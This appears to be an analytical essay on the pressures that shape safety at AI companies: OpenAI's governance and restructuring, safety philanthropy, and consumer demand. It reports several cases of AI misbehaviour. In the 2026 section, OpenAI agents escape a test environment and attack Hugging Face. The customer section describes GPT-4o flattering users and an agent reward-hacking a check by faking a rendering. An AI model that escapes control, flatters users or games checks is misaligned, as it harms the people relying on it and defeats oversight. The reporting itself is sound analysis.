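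Most employees knew none of this when they signed the letter. The board had given them one sentence about candour, and on Monday they got their second interim chief executive in three days. Nadella, whose company had $13 billion at stake, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either, and called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). Sutskever later said in a deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The board might have kept more of the staff's support if it had explained its decision.

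An explanation probably wouldn't have kept enough of the staff. Sutskever and Murati knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone. Sutskever had written the report, mostly using evidence from Murati, and she was still saying in 2026 that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both signed the letter anyway. Sutskever told the court that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his change of mind "a Hail Mary". For these two, at least, the threat of collapse mattered more than the reasons for firing Altman, which they already knew.

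The settlement gave Microsoft a say in who would oversee OpenAI next. While Altman was negotiating, he texted Microsoft executives about possible directors. GeekWire reported during the trial that Nadella rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. None of his suggestions had a background in safety, and when a lawyer asked him why, he said he didn't think safety was the problem. He also testified that the board could have ignored him. It went against Microsoft at least once, when Summers got a seat even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him too risky.

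The staff made a specific demand, and OpenAI met most of it, though no law required the company to take Altman back. He was still chief executive in late 2026. Few concessions by an AI company have such a clear cause. The timing suggests that the staff did more to bring this one about than the investors, who lobbied all weekend without changing the board's decision.

### What investors asked for next

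After the crisis, investors tried to change OpenAI's structure. Investors in a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if the company didn't convert to an ordinary for-profit structure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' profits, and a separate nonprofit that would do charitable work but no longer control the company.

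The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected to the nonprofit losing control of OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) called "engagement and prompting" by both offices.

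SoftBank was leading a new investment on the condition that the conversion closed by the end of 2025. This deadline put pressure on OpenAI and strengthened the bargaining position of everyone whose consent it needed. Microsoft used the veto it had held since 2019 to bargain for a 27% stake, the end of the cap on its returns and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work. The attorneys general used their position to win safety conditions. The conversion closed on 28 October 2025.

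| | 2019 design | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors' profits** | Capped | No cap |
| **Nonprofit's financial interest** | Everything above the cap | About 26% of the company |
| **Who appoints the directors** | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| **Microsoft's rights to technology after AGI** | None | Until 2032 |
| **Who decides that AGI has arrived** | OpenAI's board | An independent panel |

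Removing the cap was worth a lot to Microsoft. In January 2023, it had projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that by the day of the conversion, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion on paper and the nonprofit's was worth $130 billion.

The last two rows of the table matter for safety because the board has lost a way to keep dangerous technology from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Under the old agreement, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most powerful future models by declaring that AGI had arrived.

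### What power the nonprofit kept

On paper, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has more power than Anthropic's trust. Its special Class N shares let it appoint and remove all of OpenAI's directors, while the trust elects only a majority of Anthropic's. Catherine Bracy, who campaigned for California to intervene, argued in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that regulators should look at this arrangement, since the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board.

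The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the conditions on safety, and Delaware's are much the same. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of mission.

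These terms give the nonprofit a less drastic option than the one the old board used. Stopping a release for a few months would harm employees far less than losing a popular chief executive, so they would be less likely to resign over it. The requirement to keep Kolter informed also addresses the old directors' main complaint.

But in May 2026 seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. Kolter was the only exception. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The agreements also don't require OpenAI to publish the safety committee's decisions, so outsiders may never learn whether the committee has blocked a release.

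The Foundation would also lose money by being careful. In December 2026 it was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If most of that is its stake in OpenAI, a delay that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the Foundation as much as $8 billion. Directors who believe in its charitable work could see that loss as a respectable reason not to delay, one the old directors, with no such fortune to protect, did not have.

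### What changed in 2026

In May a jury deliberated for less than two hours before siding with OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of betraying its nonprofit purpose (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)).

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, shortly before the attack, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. The California agreement required a second such director by late October but did not require a safety specialist, and the uproar over the attack may explain that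 choice. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

California sued OpenAI and the Foundation on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published an independent report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta sued under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so the court may never have to decide whether the safety committee did its job.

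## What have philanthropic and public funders changed?

Donors and governments that worry about AI have funded a field of safety research that barely existed in 2015. There is much less evidence that their money changed decisions at AI companies. Some bought a say in how a company was run, some invested early in companies they expected to be careful, and most now pay for research outside the companies.

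### A board seat for $30 million

Six years before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Open Philanthropy tried to influence the company through a seat on its board. OpenAI had approached the foundation, which was financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, about money for safety research. The foundation offered broader support of $10 million a year for three years for OpenAI's general work, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board.

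Karnofsky and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), policy analysis and good basic research. Open Philanthropy said in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the work its money paid for. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only studied the risks.

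Open Philanthropy paid a high price for its seat on OpenAI's board. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI was $30 million, eight times the $3.75 million over three years that it gave the same year to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older group working on AI risk. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, namely a respected funder's endorsement.

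Open Philanthropy said it would judge its grant to OpenAI partly by whether it made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Outsiders can't easily check this because board discussions are confidential. They could see that, during the three years of the grant, OpenAI set up its for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, 33 times what the foundation had given. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it that year, and in 2023 she was one of the directors who dismissed Altman and then lost their own seats. Toner had a vote, but the staff could threaten to leave, which gave them leverage that no charity could match.

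### Investing to displace careless money

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, tried to influence AI companies as an investor. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, and was an early backer and director of DeepMind, now part of Google. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also took part, according to Anthropic (2021).

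Tallinn didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board himself but argued for someone he trusted, Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety specialist at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser served until 2024. Tallinn had doubts about the investment even when he made it. He was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone go faster.

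By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded hadn't signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, asking for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most careful of the companies, and said it could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. The delay is weak evidence of his influence, since Anthropic's founders had reportedly left OpenAI partly because they thought it neglected safety, and they might well have waited without him.

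### Did safety money speed up the race?

Critics of both deals say that people worried about AI helped to build the companies now racing to develop it. The usual reply is that other funders would have provided the money. This is fairly convincing for OpenAI, which was already two years old in 2017 and, according to Open Philanthropy, had significant funding from elsewhere. It is less certain for Anthropic, though investors were already interested in AI by 2021 and its founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time.

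An investor who accepts this reply can also claim that his shares will pay for safety work later. Suppose he invests $10 million in an AI company, and 90% of it displaces money that someone else would have invested. The company ends up with only $1 million more than it would have had. If his stake grows a hundredfold and he gives half of it to safety research, that research gets $500 million.

The weakness in this argument is that the donations may come too late. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Anthropic didn't list until November 2026, so an early investor could wait five or six years for much of the money, while the company used the $10 million straight away. The trade is a bad one if the dangerous systems arrive before the donations.

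Funders' endorsement is also harder to replace than their money. A researcher who feared AI might have refused to join an ordinary start-up building it, but would have had a reason to trust one that Tallinn and Moskovitz backed. Their support may have helped Anthropic hire the people who made it competitive, though the same people probably made it more careful. Economic models disagree on whether adding a more careful company makes the race safer. Tallinn has concluded that his investment failed, and his verdict deserves a lot of weight because he had good reason to defend the investment.

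### Paying for research outside the companies

Research grants don't require persuading a company's managers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The government hoped the programme would help safety keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also hoped that solving alignment would make people trust AI enough to adopt it and would keep Britain competitive.

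More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied for alignment research grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million (about $36 million) available from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Other grants support economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford who are trying to make training results more predictable.

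The institute expected to open a second round in summer 2026. It later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist when the project began, now leads Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has granted Resolution $160 million, more than four times the total for the Alignment Project's first round.

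Research can affect a company when the company adopts the results or hires the people involved. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student-run summer scheme with five fellows, which became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. If so, this grant may have changed the companies more than the $30 million did, although some alumni would have entered the field anyway.

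Grants also pay for outsiders who can check what companies say. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Redwood is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

The foundation has also begun to fund people leaving AI companies. Its new scheme, Project Tailwind, looks for people to found safety organisations, and the foundation thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could do more good that way. This should make it easier for worried employees to leave, but also weaken pressure for change from inside the companies, an effect Hirschman described.

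### How much money there is

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, compiled estimates for 11 funders in mid-2026. Here are the five largest:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
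| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| **All 11 funders** | **About $550 million** | **About $1.8 billion** |

These are best guesses and include some double counting. Coefficient Giving gives lower figures for its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work, of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) put that year's total at $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) counted about 86% of that as going to AI.

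The OpenAI Foundation has promised much more than it has given. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), it gave about $41 million in grants of all kinds in 2025. That is about $1 for every $4,000 of its holdings in OpenAI. In mid-2026 it was finalising more than $130 million for what it calls AI resilience. It expected to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the years ahead.

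Government programmes are smaller than philanthropic ones. The UK AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million ($88 million), while its US equivalent gets $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The new money is about as much as Coefficient gave to Resolution alone.

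All 11 funders together expected to give $1.8 billion in 2026. That is about 1% of the money Anthropic alone raised that year, which was at least $172 billion, counting its $65 billion round and the money from its listing. It is 1.3% of the roughly $141 billion Anthropic had raised over five years by June 2026.

The donors' spending looks less insignificant next to what companies spend on safety. Suppose OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion computing budget for 2026 on research, and 6% of that half on safety, the share Anthropic reported for its own research computing. OpenAI would then spend $1.5 billion on computing for safety, a little less than the 11 funders spend together. The split is a guess, but it suggests that donors can pay for about as much safety work as one leading company does, though not for anything close to its training runs.

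### Who decides what researchers study

Coefficient supplied more than 70% of the funding counted in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s 2025 estimates, so its opinions about research matter a great deal. In 2016 it limited its grant to MIRI to $500,000 because it was unconvinced by the group's approach to AI safety and found the quality of its technical work hard to judge (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*, 2017). Coefficient increased its support the next year, but MIRI still received far less than OpenAI.

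In 2025 the foundation published a detailed call for proposals on the research directions it wanted to fund. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million, which it attributes partly to the call. Applicants could see which subjects were likely to be funded before applying. But the foundation had also noticed that better AI models were making safety experiments easier, so it was partly following researchers' interests.

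The foundation Coefficient Giving has put much of its technical AI safety funding into tests of what models can do and how they behave. The page *Coefficient Giving* on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles facts about AI risk, puts the tests' share at 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants it recorded for 2024. The foundation's own total was $46 million, so the page's records are incomplete. Even if none of the missing $18 million went to such tests, their share would be about 41%.

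Public funders steer research more openly. The UK AI Security Institute required applicants to its Alignment Project to address one of two problems: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. Shortlisted teams then revised their plans with the institute's staff. Under another scheme, the Challenge Fund, the institute pays researchers monthly in arrears once they report on agreed milestones, according to its publication *Grants*. This makes it risky for researchers to change direction halfway through.

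In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good future depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the OpenAI Foundation now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle". The resilience programme, which Zaremba runs, also covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people, so alignment researchers will have to compete with these areas for the Foundation's money.

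Grant records show who got the money but not what they would have studied without it, so none of this proves that researchers changed topics to please a funder.

### Too few donors?

A field that depends on a few donors will overlook what they overlook. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far. The research group FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's principal supporters. All three are among the 11 funders counted above.

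Decisions also rest with very few people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to vet funding opportunities. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. That speed is valuable if AI is moving as fast as Coefficient thinks, but it leaves little time for anyone to disagree.

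In his letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warns his staff against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grant recipients almost like subcontractors. He prefers to fund a range of projects and respect what researchers know about their own subjects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has gone further and designed some of its grants to counter this problem. It offers some of its money as a matching pledge, which a group can claim only by raising donations elsewhere, and it favours applicants who accept these terms. If the pledge matches donations one for one, a group that wants the full $500,000 must raise another $500,000 from people who may have different views.

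New donors are probably the better remedy. By the *Bulletin*'s figures, a researcher whom Coefficient turned down in 2025 could turn to other funders with a combined budget of about $150 million. Those other funders expected to have about $780 million in 2026, and Coefficient's share of the total would fall to 56%.

### Donors who own AI shares

Much of the new money comes from AI companies' shares, so donors may lose money by funding work that would slow those companies down. The OpenAI Foundation has this conflict both when it makes grants and when it oversees releases, because it could lose billions if OpenAI delayed a model. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their holdings to charity, as have some of its employees, whose votes on special matters depend on those pledges. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution expects an enormous influx of donations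 from both companies' wealth.

If that happens, budgets for safety research will rise and fall with the price of AI shares. One advantage is that there will be more money when AI is advancing quickly and the research is most urgent. But a successful campaign for slower development could shrink the campaigners' own budgets.

Donors who own shares in an AI company sometimes still fund efforts to restrict AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, yet his stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could cost Anthropic money. The OpenAI Foundation's first four areas conflict less with OpenAI's interests. Protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, for example, helps society cope with more powerful AI without requiring anyone to build it more slowly. But the Foundation wants independent institutions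 to evaluate models, which could become uncomfortable for OpenAI if they were free to publish bad results.

Personal ties can matter as much as money. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to the foundation. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic. The disclosure let critics such as Hoffman take these ties into account, but it couldn't make the foundation's view of OpenAI impartial.

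AI companies also pay for outside safety research. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said this wouldn't influence which projects were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The UK AI Security Institute oversees the selection, which protects the first round fairly well from OpenAI's influence. Later rounds are less protected, because if the institute hopes for another donation, it has a reason not to offend OpenAI.

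Governments usually have no shares in AI companies to protect, but the British government wants these companies to invest in the country and people to use their products. A large grant from the OpenAI Foundation to a group that wants OpenAI to delay its next model would be a useful test of the foundation's independence.

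## Do customers choose safer AI products?

As the economic theory predicts, customers seem willing to pay for safety when it protects them. Individuals tell researchers they would pay several dollars a month for more privacy, and businesses have good reason to avoid AI agents that cheat or leak data. There is little sign that customers pay extra to protect others. Customers also want some things, such as agreeable chatbots with few restrictions, that reward developers for being less careful.

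### Worried people keep using AI

In an October 2026 poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 63%.

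AI use grew over roughly the same period. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38%, and the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) estimated that about one in four adults used chatbots daily. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported growing use and worsening opinion.

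Non-users probably account for only part of the worry. In the October poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people over 60, even though younger people use it more.

People can use AI and still want its development to slow down. Someone who cancels a $20 subscription loses a useful tool without slowing the industry. In the October poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. They were asking for a rule that binds every company, which customers can't bring about through their purchases. The figures on AI use therefore show that AI companies can keep growing while most of the public thinks they are going too fast, but not that people's worries are insincere.

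### What people would pay for

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) ran a choice experiment in June 2026 with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user chose one of two imaginary subscription plans, or neither, six times. The plans varied in price and in three ways of handling conversations, so the choices can be used to estimate how much each feature is worth to users.

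An extra dollar a month made people about one percentage point less likely to pick a plan. A promise that no human reviewer would read their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely to pick it. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the promise a value of about $11 a month.

| What the plan promises | Value per month, all tasks | Value per month, highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
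| No human reviewer reads conversations | $11.20 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $4.35 |

These are large sums next to a typical $20 subscription, but the choices were hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out the times when people wanted neither plan. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. People who did know used more privacy tools, and the difference was about twice that associated with a one-point rise in concern on a five-point scale. So some of the gap between concern and action comes from ignorance, which developers could reduce by stating their policies more plainly. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice.

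*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used small amounts of real money. Its 610 participants chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35, with 50 coins equal to one dollar. To get the personalised basket, they had to hand over personal data, which might leak and cost them 30 coins later. A comparison group faced the same financial risk from an ordinary lottery.

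When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half chose the AI, as did the comparison group. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak put many of them off. Of those who had to share their age, gender and income range, 34% chose the AI, compared with 56% of the comparison group. Developers can therefore lose customers by being vague about risk, which gives careful developers a reason to publish figures.

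Participants then bid for a label that would protect them from leaks in a second round. The label could be worth at most 15 coins to them, the difference between the two baskets, yet those who had used the AI bid 17.7 on average. Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for transparency. However, the comparison group bid about as much to escape the lottery, so people may have been paying to avoid any uncertainty. Bids could range from 0 to 30, and people unsure what to offer may have bid near the middle. The clearest sign that privacy mattered is that people who learned their data had leaked then raised their bids by about 3 coins, while people who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs.

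Labels affect what people think of AI products. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased their trust in it and their willingness to use it. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) showed 102 people an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant with labels for low, medium or high data security. People accepted bigger price rises for better ratings. They trusted products with no label about as much as those with a medium rating. Voluntary labels can therefore reward the most careful companies without doing much harm to the least careful, which would do best to show no label.

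Worry about privacy may not keep people from buying AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports on a survey about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee, but privacy concern made no clear difference.

Nearly all of this research is about protecting the customer. None of these studies asked people to pay for a lower risk to strangers, which many safety-oriented choices provide.

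### When customers prefer flattery

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had released the update after users in a small trial liked it, although some of its own testers had said that something felt slightly off.

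Users' preferences helped to cause that problem, though their complaints also helped to fix it. In August 2025, however, users pushed to keep an agreeable model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The protest clearly caused the change, because the demand was specific and OpenAI reversed a decision it had only just made. OpenAI had removed the model mainly to simplify ChatGPT, so the protesters didn't overturn a safety decision, but they showed the company that removing an agreeable chatbot can provoke a backlash.

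The concession lasted about six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with several other old models, and said that just 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Since only paying subscribers could choose it, that figure understates how much people liked it.

Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, and they disagree about how much of it users want. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. Those told they were right became 25% more convinced of it and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues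 (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery. Their comparison doesn't quite support that, because they compared the flattering chatbot with one that condemned the user. People may simply dislike being condemned, and many might have been just as happy with a polite, balanced chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already somewhat flattering, with one instructed to make users feel confident in their first instinct. The 1,500 participants used the chatbots for decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. They rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies.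 All of them flattered users, but there was no clear trend towards more flattery since 2024.

The two findings are consistent if people like some agreement but tire of too much. If so, the market won't make chatbots endlessly more flattering, but it won't remove their existing flattery either. The kind of conversation probably matters too. People want to be right when they ask about an investment but may want support when they describe a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know which model they were using, preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o were probably attached to it for reasons that a short test about money doesn't measure.

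### What business buyers ask for

Before a large company buys AI software, its security and legal staff usually want to know who can see its data, how long the supplier keeps it and whether the supplier will train models on it. They often ask for an outside auditor's report on the supplier's security, and they negotiate over reliability and who pays if something goes wrong. The person who uses the product often has no part in these decisions. Zou found that 72% of paying users of Microsoft's Copilot had their subscription through an employer or a school.

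Business buyers care about safety because they bear much of the cost when an AI model causes an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) builds an economic model on this idea. In it, companies bargain with a developer over the fee for access to a language model, which makes their work cheaper but sometimes causes accidents that the companies have to pay for.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a safer version of a model would save each of 1,000 business customers $1 million a year in accident costs. Together they would pay up to $1 billion more a year for it. If bargaining splits that gain equally, the developer earns an extra $500 million a year, so it will do the safety work only if the work costs less than that. If it costs $700 million a year, the developer won't do it, even though its customers would save $1 billion.

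A minimum safety standard can fill that gap. In the paper's model, it raises investment in safety, but a very strict standard cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The incentive is strongest for failures that the customer has to clean up.

Cheating by AI agents can harm customers. In reward hacking, an agent finds a way to pass a check without doing the task. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs a test for this called CheatBench, found an agent using an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A company that paid for that rendering would have lost money. Safety researchers also worry that a model that learns to deceive a checker on small jobs may do the same on dangerous ones. Developers who fix the problem to please customers therefore also do some of the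 work that safety researchers want.

Business customers also have more power individually. The New Republic reports that two of them account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. PitchBook estimated that businesses supply about 80% of the company's revenue, so these two customers bring in roughly as much as all of its individual subscribers. But SpaceX and Microsoft may not use that power to push for safety, because both sell their own AI products and need capable models for them.

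Individual users can still affect sales to businesses. Anthropic's prospectus calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. A subscriber who cancels in protest may therefore cost the company more than $20 a month, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much more.

### What safeguards cost in sales

Safety and customers' wishes can conflict directly over data retention. A developer that wants to catch people using its model for cyberattacks needs to keep some conversations to look for patterns. A hospital or a law firm may have promised its clients that no one will keep their information. Both positions are reasonable, and a developer that insists on keeping the data will lose some of these customers to one that doesn't.

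Anthropic's prospectus discusses data-retention issues with Claude Fable, one of its most capable models. These issues are among the reasons thezvi gave for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic did lose much business over its data-retention terms, this would be an unusually clear case of customers rejecting a product because of a precaution. Individuals in Zou's survey wanted much the same as these businesses. The promise they valued most was that no human would read their conversations, which would rule out one way of detecting misuse.

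Refusals cause a similar problem. A security firm that tests its clients' defences needs a model that will write attack code, but its requests can be hard to distinguish from a criminal's. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is on general sale, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets the company keep some of the sales it would lose because of strict safeguards, but it has to judge applicants. More broadly, The New Republic reported that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

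Some precautions seem to do little to make an AI model less competitive. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Six weeks after its release, it was the leading open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Removing the data is a sensible precaution for open-weight models because people who download one can train it to stop refusing requests, but can't so easily give it knowledge it never had.

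The case is a limited test of the market. The index ranks ability, so Kimi's lead doesn't prove that it kept every customer who wanted help with hacking. Moonshot also gave up only part of a large improvement, since its previous model had scored just 33% on the same hacking test. A developer that had to make its new model less capable than its last might lose far more.

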